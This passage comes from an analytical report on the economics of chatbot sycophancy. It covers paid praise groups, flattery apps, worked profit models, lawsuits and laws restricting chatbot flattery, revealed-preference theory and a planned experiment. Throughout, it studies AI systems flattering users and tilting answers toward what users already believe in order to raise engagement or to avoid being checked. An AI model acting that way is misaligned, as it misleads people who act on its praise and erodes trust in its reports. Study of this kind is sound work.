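| Zhang (2019), in *Flattery-as-a-Service Sweeps Chinese Social Media* | 5 minutes, across various sellers | 20 to 128 yuan | 4 to 26 yuan |

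At the time, 128 yuan was about $19, nearly the price of a month of ChatGPT Plus. These are mostly asking prices and do not show how many sessions anyone sold. Searches for the term on Baidu, China's largest search engine, did rise quickly, from none on a Sunday to more than 14,000 by Thursday, according to TechNode.

The groups are evidence that praise can be worth having even when it doesn't seem sincere. A member of a free group told Yao, "I know the compliments are not real, but they still make me happy." A woman who paid 10 yuan for a session said five minutes was enough to make her happy. Fogg and Nass's participants also enjoyed praise they knew was empty, but they didn't pay for it.

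Much of the appeal, however, was the wit. When the student complained that stress was making his hair fall out, one person told him that baldness was a sign of a future doctorate. The seller who charged 80 yuan advertised students who could write well, which suggests that customers wanted more than approval. Some people bought sessions as presents, including a woman who surprised her boyfriend on his birthday.

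Customers also got the attention of real people, which a chatbot could not provide even if it could write the jokes. One group member said the praise made him happy because, for a moment, "a group of people pay full attention to you alone". The woman who had paid for a session ended it by asking to join the group.

Chinese customs may have made the groups more appealing. What's on Weibo notes that people in China often deny compliments out of politeness, whereas customers of a praise group could simply enjoy them. People outside China seek praise too. Toast Me, a free Reddit forum where people ask strangers for kind words, had about 92,000 subscribers at the time.

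Critics called members of the praise groups shallow, and students at two leading universities debated whether *penpen* groups, which scold people, would do them more good. A psychologist told Yao that the praise groups would be short-lived. These reports all date from the first weeks of the craze, when many customers were trying the groups out of curiosity. They show that people will buy open flattery once, as a joke or a treat, but not whether they will keep buying it.

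### What these products have in common

An openly flattering chatbot would break its promise if it gave an honest criticism. Most of the products here would not.

| Product | What the seller mainly offers | Would honest criticism break the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Friendly style | A warm sounding board | No |
| Companion apps | Company, affection and stories | Not necessarily, if it is kind or in character |
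| Politically congenial chatbots | A group's view of the truth | Only if it goes against the group |
| SocialAI | An audience of the user's choosing | Only if she has chosen nothing but fans |
| Daily-affirmation apps | General encouragement | Yes, but they do not judge anyone's work |
| Flatter AI | Praise at a level the user sets | Yes, at the higher levels |
| Paid praise groups | Jokes, attention and praise | Yes |

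Even the praise groups rarely sold false judgments that anyone would act on. People paid for a performance of praise and kept their own opinion of their work. Strangers told the student with the unfinished paper that it was perfect, but their praise didn't lead him to hand it in, and he told Yao that he wasn't really worried about it anyway.

A sycophantic assistant is more dangerous in this respect, because a customer may believe its praise and act on it. Hardly anyone seems to sell one openly.

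### How much does a missing product prove?

The lack of a popular flattery app rules out some kinds of demand. If such an app attracted one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, it would have 90,000 customers. At $0.99 a month, it would take in about $1.1 million a year. It would also have about 1,800 ratings if it matched SocialAI's rate of about one rating for every 50 estimated installs. An app of that size would be easy to find, and Flatter AI and Compliments AI are both far smaller.

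No app with "flatter" or "compliment" in its name appears to have found a large market, though a better app with a large advertising budget might. Not finding a product is also weaker evidence that none exists when sellers avoid those words. An app that promises "support" or "positivity" may flatter its users constantly, and chatbots that people build for themselves aren't listed in app stores.

How much the absence should count depends on how likely a successful product would have been if the demand existed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that many people would pay for open flattery. If such demand would almost certainly have produced a visible success by now, say with a probability of 95%, then finding none should reduce her estimate to about 5%. If the probability was only 40%, because free chatbots already supply enough praise or because firms are wary of the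 label, her estimate should fall only to about 38%. (Both figures allow a 2% chance of a success without widespread demand.)

The lower probability seems more realistic, so the failure of flattery apps is modest evidence against a large market for labelled flattery. It is almost no evidence about how much people enjoy the agreeableness they already get from chatbots. The failure would be stronger evidence if large firms had good commercial reasons to sell open flattery and had tried.

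## When would it pay a firm to sell flattery?

Large firms probably have only weak commercial reasons to sell a product labelled as a flatterer. Such a product earns money only from people willing to buy one, while making a firm's ordinary chatbot slightly more agreeable affects every customer. Keeping ordinary customers slightly longer can therefore be worth more than selling to a small group of enthusiasts. Firms have not published the numbers needed to check this.

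### Three strategies compared

Suppose a firm has 1,000,000 subscribers and makes $10 a month from each after running costs. It can choose one of three strategies:

- **Candid default:** the chatbot praises people and agrees with them only when they have earned it.
- **Agreeable default:** the chatbot is mildly sycophantic, and the firm does not mention this.
- **Openly flattering product:** the main chatbot stays candid, and the firm sells a labelled flatterer separately.

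With the candid default, 5% of subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber stays for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months and is worth $200. Compared with that, each of the other strategies changes the firm's profit by

people reached × extra profit from each − customers drawn away × $200 − reputation cost − expected legal cost.

Every subscriber gets the agreeable default, but only those who buy the flattering product get it. The extra profit from each person depends on the price and how long they stay. Customers drawn away are those who buy the flattering product and drop the main subscription. The reputation cost is the profit lost from people who stop trusting the firm. The expected legal cost is the chance of a legal bill multiplied by its size.

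All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Agreeable default | Openly flattering product |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Extra profit from each | $4.08 | $20 |
| Total extra profit | $4.1m | $0.4m |
| Customers drawn away | none | −$0.2m |
| Reputation cost | −$0.5m | −$0.1m |
| Expected legal cost | −$1.0m | −$0.2m |
| **Change in profit** | **+$2.6m** | **−$0.1m** |

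The agreeable default lowers monthly cancellations from 5% to 4.9%, which lengthens the average subscription to 20.4 months. The flattering product brings in $4 a month from each buyer for five months, and one buyer in twenty drops the main subscription. The agreeable default has a 1% chance of leading to a $100 million legal bill, compared with 0.2% for the flattering product, which has far fewer users.

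Each buyer of the flattering product brings in almost five times as much extra profit as a subscriber to the agreeable default, but there are only a fiftieth as many buyers as subscribers. Even with no other costs, the product would earn just $0.4 million.

### What would reverse the result?

The next table changes the assumptions. The candid default is always zero, because the other strategies are measured against it.

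| What changes | Agreeable default | Openly flattering product | Most profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of flattery pay and stay like ordinary subscribers | +$2.6m | +$3.5m | Flattering product |
| 30% of subscribers buy flattery, not 2% | +$2.6m | +$2.7m | Flattering product, narrowly |
| Agreeableness lowers cancellations only to 4.97% | −$0.3m | −$0.1m | Candid default |
| The agreeable default has a 5% chance of the legal bill | −$1.4m | −$0.1m | Candid default |
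| The same 5% chance, and the flattering product draws nobody away | −$1.4m | +$0.1m | Flattering product, narrowly |

So the flattering product needs either a very large audience or a devoted one. Making the agreeable default less profitable does not help the flattering product much, because the firm can choose to be candid instead.

A start-up with no other product has no subscribers to lose and no reputation to protect. The same 20,000 buyers would earn it $0.2 million after legal costs, so it would make a profit if it spent less than $10 on finding each one. This may be why the few apps that come close to selling open flattery are made by small developers.

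A large firm could also offer flattery as a free setting inside its main chatbot. If the same 20,000 people then cancelled at 4% a month instead of 5%, they would stay for an average of 25 months instead of 20, which is worth $50 each, or $1 million in total. That is more than twice what the separate product takes in, and users would not have to buy a product with an embarrassing name. OpenAI takes a similar approach with its warmth and enthusiasm controls, though it promises a tone rather than agreement.

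### How realistic are the numbers?

The 2% audience roughly matches the share of ChatGPT's subscribers who were still choosing GPT-4o before it was retired. But GPT-4o wasn't labeled as a flatterer, so 2% may be too high for a product that is. The $5 price may also be too high, since Flatter AI charges $0.99. Some customers of China's praise groups paid far more, but for only five minutes of praise, and perhaps only once.

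The most important unknown is how long customers would stay. Participants rated Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot lower than the default, which suggests that some agreeableness helps. OpenAI's A/B tests of April 2025 suggest the same, but neither result shows how many people would cancel a subscription. Buyers of open flattery may plausibly leave soon, because some people who tried SocialAI tired of its agreeable followers within a week.

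It is hard to say whether a flattering product would help or hurt the firm's main chatbot. It might make the main chatbot look honest by comparison, or it might make customers wonder how much of that chatbot's praise is also flattery.

Keeping quiet does not fully protect a firm's reputation either. Noshin and colleagues found that many Reddit users already believed sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep people using ChatGPT. Firms face this suspicion even if they don't sell flattery, though selling it openly would confirm it.

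### What firms supply now

Firms' behaviour gives some indication of what they find profitable. All 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more support than opposition to the user's leaning, and all tended to agree with people and flatter them. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. The share of supporting considerations fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance (p = 0.77). Making three of the models reason for longer before answering did not change the result much.

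If extra flattery reliably won customers, firms would probably have added more of it over two years of fierce competition, since they could have done so with a single instruction. The flat trend suggests that firms gain little from adding more. It also suggests that they gain little from making their systems more candid, or that they have found this hard to do.

But the similarity between firms does not show that they chose this level. They train their models on similar text with similar methods, and sycophancy appears even before anyone rates a reply. The test also used single replies, without the stored memories that make some chatbots more agreeable. In 27% of cases, the AI model that graded the replies found no considerations on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann counted those replies as balanced. That would include any reply that contained only praise, though their separate measure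 of flattery, which also shows no trend, should have detected it.

### Subscriptions, advertising and business customers

How much a firm gains from flattery depends on who pays it and for what. A subscription brings in the same amount however long the customer chats, but the firm pays for the computing power each conversation uses. Advertising brings in more when people stay longer. Suppose an hour of conversation costs 5 cents to run and can carry 8 cents' worth of advertisements. If flattery makes someone chat for ten more hours a month, a firm funded by advertising makes 30 cents more profit that month, while a firm funded by subscriptions makes 50 cents less.

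The subscription firm can still gain if the flattered customer takes longer to cancel. If the extra conversation cuts the firm's monthly profit from $10 to $9.50, a customer who would have stayed 20 months has to stay just over 21 for the firm to break even. A subscription firm can therefore profit from flattery that makes people want to renew, while a firm that sells advertising can also profit from flattery that only keeps them talking.

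More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users have no consumer subscription. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which gives it more reason to care how long those users stay. But advertisers also want an audience that trusts what it reads, so a chatbot known for empty praise could be a poor place to advertise.

Business customers have the clearest reason to pay for accuracy. An employee may enjoy hearing that a sales forecast is sound, but the employer loses money if it isn't. In the earlier bakery example, an honest critic was worth up to $9,500 to Marta on one lease decision. A chain making 100 such decisions should be willing to pay up to $950,000. Few individuals have that much at stake in what a chatbot tells them.

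### Why employers pay to avoid "yes men"

Economists studied this problem in human employees long before chatbots. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that workers have a reason to echo their supervisor when their pay depends on the supervisor's judgment of their work. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss wants to know some number, and an employee can work hard to estimate it. If nobody will learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's estimate only by comparing it with other estimates, such as her own.

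Suppose a boss expects sales of 140 units and promises an analyst $1,000, minus $10 for each unit by which his estimate differs from hers. He does careful research and estimates 100. He earns $600 if he reports that number, but the full $1,000 if he finds out what she expects and reports 140. In that case, she learns nothing from his research.

The boss could pay the worker a fixed salary instead. He would then have no reason to copy her, but less reason to work hard. Prendergast shows that firms may do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honest reports.

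When users can't check an answer, a thumbs-up button is much like the analyst's bonus. A business can sometimes do better by choosing a supplier after testing chatbots on questions it can already answer, such as last year's sales, but a person asking about a quarrel with her sister has no such test.

Overcoming Bias also points out a problem with the theory. Bosses who wanted honest estimates would hide their own opinions until the employee had reported, but many state them from the start. One possible reason is that their own bosses will think better of managers whose staff agree with them. Such a manager may prefer a chatbot that endorses the plan he is about to present. So business customers are likely to pay for candour mainly when the person choosing the chatbot also bears the consequences of its mistakes.

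### What flattery could cost in court

The legal risk has grown. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that nine state courts are now set to consider many of the same claims. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but they also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

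In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. Average time spent is a reasonable answer to a claim about engagement, but it can hide a small number of very heavy users.

Levy also mentions a settlement that could help estimate the cost. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state about teenagers and social media. If OpenAI had a 5% chance of paying that much because of sycophancy, the expected cost would be $900 million, or about $1 for each of its 900 million weekly users. The 5% is invented, and sycophancy is only one part of the states' case. In the example above, the agreeable default also cost $1 per user, which used up about a quarter of the gain.

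Labelling the product openly as a flatterer might reduce this risk, because the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving people. They say, for example, that it falsely described its product as "trustworthy and reliable", which a firm that openly sells flattery would be unlikely to do. But a label would not defend the firm against the claims about physical harm, and would make it difficult to argue that the flattery was an accident.

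### Laws that mention flattery

Some new rules restrict flattery directly.

| Where | What the rule restricts | Whom it protects | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | "Flattery or sycophancy" | Under-18s, and adults whose age the firm has not checked | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington State | "Excessive praise" meant to create attachment or prolong use | Under-18s | Lawsuits under consumer protection law | 1 January 2027 |
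| China | "Excessively catering to users" and making them dependent | All users of emotional-interaction services | Fines of up to about $30,000; suspension | 15 July 2026 |

New York's law is the broadest. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) forbids a firm to provide flattery unless the firm has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. The law therefore affects adults too, although ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes it as a law about children. Unless later regulations allow it, a user's own statement that she is an adult is not enough. The definition of a covered chatbot includes any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, which seems to describe ChatGPT.

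This could change the profit comparison. In the invented example, one $25,000 penalty would wipe out the extra profit from about 6,100 subscribers to the agreeable default. A firm that kept that default would have to check the age of every user in New York, while a firm that sold flattery as a separate product would have to check only its buyers, who already give payment details. The law makes no exception for labelled flattery, but complying may cost less when few people receive it.

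Enforcement will be difficult. The law does not define flattery or sycophancy, and Ye and colleagues surveyed specialists and found only weak agreement about which behaviours count. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious firm might therefore make its chatbot colder than the law requires.

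Washington's rule is narrower. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) restricts praise only if it is excessive and designed to build attachment or keep a minor talking. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that individuals can sue under the law, so a firm could face lawsuits from them as well as from the attorney general.

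China's rules cover adults too, but only in services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and services that answer factual questions are exempt, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The fines are trivial for a large company, but regulators can also shut down a service, and app stores must check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments. Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, quotes a law school dean who expects firms to stop pursuing "high user stickiness" as a result.

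Most other American rules deal with flattery only indirectly, if at all. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) find in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve laws require firms to tell people that they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Eleven of the twelve exempt chatbots used for business purposes. The law therefore adds most to the cost of flattery in consumer products and least in business products, where customers already have good reasons to avoid it.

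### What developers say they aim for

The large developers say they do not want to sell flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, says the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". When someone asks for criticism of their work, it should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that the company intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution for Claude, tells the model not to flatter people or try to make them rely on it.

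Cheng and colleagues counter that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that the Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic when OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025. It attributes the flattery to training that taught the model to please people immediately instead of helping them. OpenAI has since published only summaries of how it fixed the problem, so outsiders can't easily check its work.

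That episode shows that a written policy can fail when flattery improves a firm's metrics, and that a firm may reverse course within days when flattery becomes embarrassing. OpenAI also gets to decide which time spent with ChatGPT is "non-beneficial". In October 2025, it set a goal of raising daily users by 5%. Such a goal doesn't require anyone to choose flattery, but it gives employees a reason to keep whatever raises the number.

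The critics' argument is more convincing for a small amount of agreeableness than for further increases. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a better model won people over, but extra sycophancy did not. A firm that cares only about engagement should therefore avoid a cold chatbot but spend most of its money on making the chatbot capable.

### Would competition reduce flattery?

Competition can trap firms into being more agreeable than they would like. Suppose two firms share 1,000,000 customers, each worth $200. If only one firm is agreeable, it wins 52% of the customers. Being agreeable costs a firm $1.5 million in reputation and legal risk. The table shows one firm's profit.

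| | Rival is candid | Rival is agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is candid | $100m | $96m |
| Firm is agreeable | $102.5m | $98.5m |

The firm earns more by being agreeable, whatever its rival does. But if both firms are agreeable, each earns $98.5 million, less than if both had stayed candid. A rule requiring both to be candid would therefore leave them better off. This may be one reason an OpenAI spokesman, responding to the states' lawsuits, asked for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

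Competition should not push flattery up forever, because beyond the satiation point, more flattery adds to a firm's costs without attracting more customers.

Easy switching strengthens these incentives. If people can move their history and preferences to another chatbot in a minute, small differences in how much they enjoy a conversation have a larger effect on which firm keeps them as customers. A firm can then lose customers because its chatbot is too cold or because its flattery is annoying. When switching is hard, the firm is less likely to lose them for either reason.

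Switching also makes it easier to get a second opinion. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that competition between independent news outlets can reduce bias, because readers can compare reports and find out who was wrong. Someone who asks two chatbots about the same business plan could do the same. But if both favour the plan because she has told them it is hers, the second opinion will only make her more confident. She would learn more by presenting the plan as somebody else's.

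Checking a chatbot's answers can even encourage sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a firm that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised to a user who doesn't know how reliable it is on her topic. The firm gains nothing from agreement itself, but if the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, it does best by shifting some answers towards what she already believes.

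Suppose Marta expects to pay $3,000 a month in rent and the chatbot's best estimate is $3,800. If it told her $3,800, she would probably look that up, and might discover that the chatbot knows little about local rents. She is less likely to check an answer of $3,300. If she checked every answer equally often, the firm would instead have an incentive to exaggerate, pushing its answers away from what she believes. In the model, no pattern of checking makes the truth the most profitable answer.

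This is a theory, not a finding about real firms, but most people probably do check surprising answers more often. The theory implies that a firm could profit from sycophancy even if no customer enjoyed being agreed with. It also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic, depending on how reliable the chatbot is on each, which researchers could test.

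## Which should count, what people say or what they choose?

People say they want candour, but firms that track their behaviour find that they like some agreeableness. This could mean that users like being agreed with and don't want to admit it, or that chatbots exploit a weakness, depending on whether one trusts behaviour or surveys. Economists were arguing about this kind of conflict long before chatbots existed, and many now think the answer depends on how people came to make the choice.

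### The case for trusting choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson began to rebuild consumer theory around what people are observed to buy. Earlier economists had started from preferences, often understood as pleasure, and worked out what people would choose. Revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats preferences as only a formal description of them, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. An economist doesn't need to know why people choose as they do, only whether their choices are consistent. If Marta, the would-be baker, picks an agreeable chatbot over a candid one at the same price, consistency requires that she not pick the candid one the next time she has the same options.

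Trusting what people choose makes sense when studying flattery, since people can ask for honesty in a survey without giving anything up. It also protects them from experts who think they know better. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, criticise this approach but accept it for a child who chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Nobody else can say that she really wanted vanilla. By the same reasoning, perhaps nobody can tell an adult who chooses a flattering AI system that she really wanted to hear she was wrong.

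*Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* defends a stricter view, that we can deduce people's particular desires only from what they actually do. On that view, someone who says in a survey that she wants honesty has shown only that she wanted to give that answer.

Choices about chatbots might easily fail the consistency test, though. Marta may want the candid chatbot for her tax return and the agreeable one after a quarrel with her sister. An economist can count these choices as consistent by treating "a chatbot for tax" and "a chatbot for quarrels" as different products. But drawing that distinction requires knowing what Marta wants a chatbot for, and the theory was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

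### Why the reason for a choice matters

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, made a similar objection. His main example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two prisoners who stay loyal out of duty behave as if each cared about the other's sentence, though each may care only about her own. An observer who sees only their behaviour will get their preferences wrong. Sen also thought that economists exaggerated how hard it is to learn about people by talking to them.

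The ratings that firms collect have the same problem. A thumbs-up for a polite chatbot looks the same as a thumbs-up for a useful answer. But the objection applies to requests for candour too. A user who tells her chatbot to be brutal may do so because she thinks serious people should welcome criticism, and may then skip the criticism when she gets it.

### Five conditions that make choices unreliable

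Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They identify five conditions under which the two tend to differ. Their examples come mostly from saving and investment, but all five conditions apply to chatbots.

The first is passive choice. At four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans, between 25% and 43% of new employees were in the plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them unless they objected. Employees' views about retirement can hardly have differed that much, so most of them must have been accepting the default. About three-quarters of regular chatbot users in Britain leave the tone settings alone, so how agreeable their chatbots are mainly reflects the developer's choice.

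Choices are a less reliable guide to what people want when the options are complex. Beshears and colleagues cite research in which the share of employees who joined a savings plan was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on its menu. People also make more mistakes about options they don't understand. A chatbot's sycophancy is harder to look up than a fund's fees. To measure it herself, Marta would have to describe the same decision to each chatbot twice, leaning a different way each time, and compare the answers.

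People can learn from mistakes they can see. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. People who follow a chatbot's bad advice rarely get such clear feedback. If Marta's bakery fails after two years, she may blame the rent or the weather, and she will never see what would have happened if the chatbot had been more critical of her plan. A programmer finds out within seconds if her code crashes, so her choice of chatbot is better evidence of her interests than Marta's choice is of hers.

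Marketing is the fourth condition. Some index funds that track the same American shares charge ten times as much as others, and better service doesn't explain the difference. Investors who choose the expensive funds are probably making a mistake. Beshears and colleagues are less sure about people who prefer Pepsi in a blind tasting but buy Coke, because the familiar bottle may add real enjoyment. A compliment on Marta's sense of humour is like the Coke bottle, because she can enjoy it without losing anything. A false compliment on her business plan is more like the expensive fund, because it misleads her about what she is getting.

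The last condition, a trade-off over time, could by itself make people's choices differ from what they say. Suppose reading honest criticism would lower Marta's happiness by 4 units now, and the resulting improvements would raise it by 6 units a week later. Like many people, she gives anything in the future half the weight she gives the present.

On Sunday, thinking about Monday: −(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1

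On Monday itself: −4 + (½ × 6) = −1

A person may sincerely say that she wants criticism, then ask for encouragement the next day. Surveys mostly record what people say they want, while experiments in which people talk to a chatbot and then rate it mostly record what they choose.

Beshears and colleagues think self-reports deserve some weight, since it would be strange to work out what people want without considering their own views. But they do not conclude that surveys should override choices. They describe a company where two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. The employees may have lacked willpower, or they may not have wanted to save more very much.

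### When a longer conversation leaves the user worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models online platforms whose users have this kind of inner conflict. It compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. The host means well but can't tell which is true from the empty bowl.

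Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side decides whether to visit the platform and would like to leave once she has got what she came for. But whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, she goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this pull "moreishness". They had posts and videos in mind, but an item could also be a chatbot's reply. Four numbers describe a visit:

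- *v*, the average value of a reply while she still has a use for the conversation;
- *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing;
- *q*, the chance after each reply that she still has a use for another;
- *p*, the chance that a reply tempts her to continue regardless.

On average,

number of replies = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the useful part of the conversation, and the second covers the part she would rather have skipped. If the net benefit is negative, she doesn't visit.

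Suppose that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the useful part lasts five replies and is worth 5. The firm then makes its chatbot more flattering. In one version, flattery only makes users want more replies. In the other, it also makes the replies more worth reading, raising *v* to 2 + 0.8*p*.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Replies per visit | Net benefit if flattery is only moreish | Net benefit if flattery also adds value |
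|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 | 0 |

The firm sees only the second column, which is the same in both cases. Adding flattery makes conversations longer, so a firm that treats length as a sign of satisfaction will keep adding it. If flattery only makes the user want to keep talking, every increase harms her. If it also adds value, the first increase helps her but later ones don't. In both cases, the level of flattery that produces the longest conversations leaves her with no net benefit, and slightly more makes her quit abruptly, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

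The firm in this model wants its users to be happy. It goes wrong by assuming that their behaviour shows what makes them happy, not out of greed. A firm paid by advertisers would have less reason to notice the mistake.

If the model is right, how often people return is better evidence of what they value than how long they stay, because they think before deciding to visit but may stay on impulse. When OpenAI tested its flattering update in April 2025, users were more likely to come back to it daily, which is some reason to think they valued it. But the model assumes that people decide to open ChatGPT, and many may do it out of habit.

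It is not clear that flattery makes people want to keep chatting. A chatbot's user normally has to type something to continue, whereas a video feed can play the next item by itself. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, people exchanged an average of 3.57 messages and replies per topic with the objective chatbot, 3.38 with the default and 3.28 with the most sycophantic version. These differences could easily be chance, and if anything they suggest that flattery shortens conversations. But participants were doing a paid task and had a limit of seven exchanges, so they had little reason to linger. Someone talking to a chatbot about a break-up might behave differently.

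Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that a user's considered judgement about what is good for them is right. That seems fair when the choice is whether to eat a bowl of crisps, but it is less obvious when a lonely person meant to chat with an AI for ten minutes and stayed for an hour.

### Five explanations of the gap

People ask for honesty and then favour an agreeable chatbot, and there are at least five possible explanations. Each has a different implication for whether to give weight to what people say or what they choose.

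| Explanation | Observation that would single it out | What should count if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| People misreport: they want agreement but don't like to say so | Fewer of them ask for honesty when nobody can trace their answers, and their choices stay the same | Choices |
| They are choosing something else, such as feeling understood | They switch to a candid chatbot that makes them feel just as well understood | Choices between chatbots that differ only in candour |
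| They can't detect flattery | They switch once they learn which replies were wrong or unearned | Choices made with that knowledge |
| They lack self-control | Knowing which chatbot is which, they choose candour for next week and flattery for today | Choices made in advance, which should match their words |
| They want some agreeableness but no more | Knowing which is which, they choose the default over both a colder chatbot and a more flattering one, for today and for next week | Both, because they don't conflict |

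Embarrassment probably doesn't explain why so many crowdworkers ask for truth, because people typing an answer into an online form have little reason to impress anyone. But people can also deceive themselves, and more privacy wouldn't change that.

The second has better support, because people who chose the agreeing chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tended to say that it had understood them best. However, they gave this reason after choosing, and they didn't have the option of a chatbot that was both understanding and frank.

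People seem to have trouble detecting flattery, since participants in several experiments called sycophantic chatbots objective or unbiased. But warning people that a chatbot might be sycophantic reduced their interest in it only a little. Either the warnings were too vague to help them spot flattery in their own conversations, or failing to spot it explains only a small part of their interest in sycophantic chatbots.

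No published experiment seems to have tested self-control directly. A firm could easily do so by letting users lock their chatbot into a candid style for a week, with no way to switch back. Only people who expect to give in to the temptation of flattery would want the lock, since those who simply enjoy flattery have no reason to accept it and those who simply prefer candour don't need it. Some websites offer a similar commitment by letting people bet money on keeping their own resolutions.

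The last explanation fits the experiments on agreement best, because neither Naveed and Fain nor Conlon and Schwardmann found any sign that people wanted more agreeableness than the default. But neither pair told participants which version was which, so neither made the observation in the table.

If this explanation is right, much of the gap comes from the survey question. A person who asks for honesty is probably imagining a tactful friend, and no chatbot in these experiments was much like one. Naveed and Fain's objective version was franker than the default but also curter.

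Several explanations can be true of the same person. Marta may not notice flattery about her rent, may choose comfort over criticism when she is tired, and may always want a polite tone.

### An experiment that reveals the right answers

An experiment by Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, could help show whether people choose sycophantic AI because they like sycophancy or because they don't notice it. They registered their design in May 2026, before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards. No results seem to have been published by early December.

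The researchers planned to have 800 American adults answer 40 multiple-choice questions each. Half would get questions on maths and English usage, and the other half on politically sensitive facts about groups in American society. On 30 of the questions, participants would then see an answer that appeared to be written by an AI, say how likely it was to be correct, and rate it from 0 to 5 stars. The researchers would randomise whether this answer matched the participant's and whether it was correct.

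The most important feature is when participants learn the truth. Half rate each answer before learning it, as the people who rate replies for AI developers usually do, and half rate each answer afterwards. Suppose that people in the first group who got a question wrong give 4 stars to an AI that agreed with them and 3 to one that corrected them. If people in the second group who got it wrong give 1 and 5 instead, the first group liked agreement because they took it for accuracy. If the second group also give 4 and 3, they like being agreed with even when they know that both they and the AI were wrong.

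Participants also have a reason to rate sincerely. The researchers adapted a method in which employers rate invented CVs, knowing that their ratings will determine which real candidates they hear about. In the adapted version, the researchers tell participants to rate answers by what they would like an AI assistant to give them, then ask how much they would pay for access to an AI that fits their ratings.

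That price could connect taste to demand in a way no published study has. If people whose ratings reward false agreement will pay as much for an AI that matches their taste as people whose ratings reward accuracy, a firm could earn money from both groups. The price still wouldn't show what people would pay for an openly flattering chatbot, because the offer describes the AI as a good match for the customer. Most people would rather buy a good match than a flatterer, even if the two gave identical answers.

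Caprini and colleagues plan to compare wrong answers that agree with the participant to wrong answers that disagree. This comparison could mislead. Suppose people get 60% of the questions right. When they are right, the AI contradicts them a quarter of the time, which is 15% of all questions. When they are wrong, the version that agrees less gives a different wrong answer 28% of the time, which is about 11% of all questions. So more than half of the wrong answers that disagree would contradict someone who was right. People may mark these down because they resent being wrongly corrected, not because they like flattery. In Chatbot Arena, too, voters seemed to dislike unwarranted challenges more than they liked unwarranted agreement. The researchers could avoid the problem by looking only at questions the participant got wrong.

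The experiment should easily detect an effect if there is one, because the smallest effect in the pilot was 0.62 standard deviations and the full sample can reliably detect one of 0.14. The registration does not include the direction of the pilot's effects.

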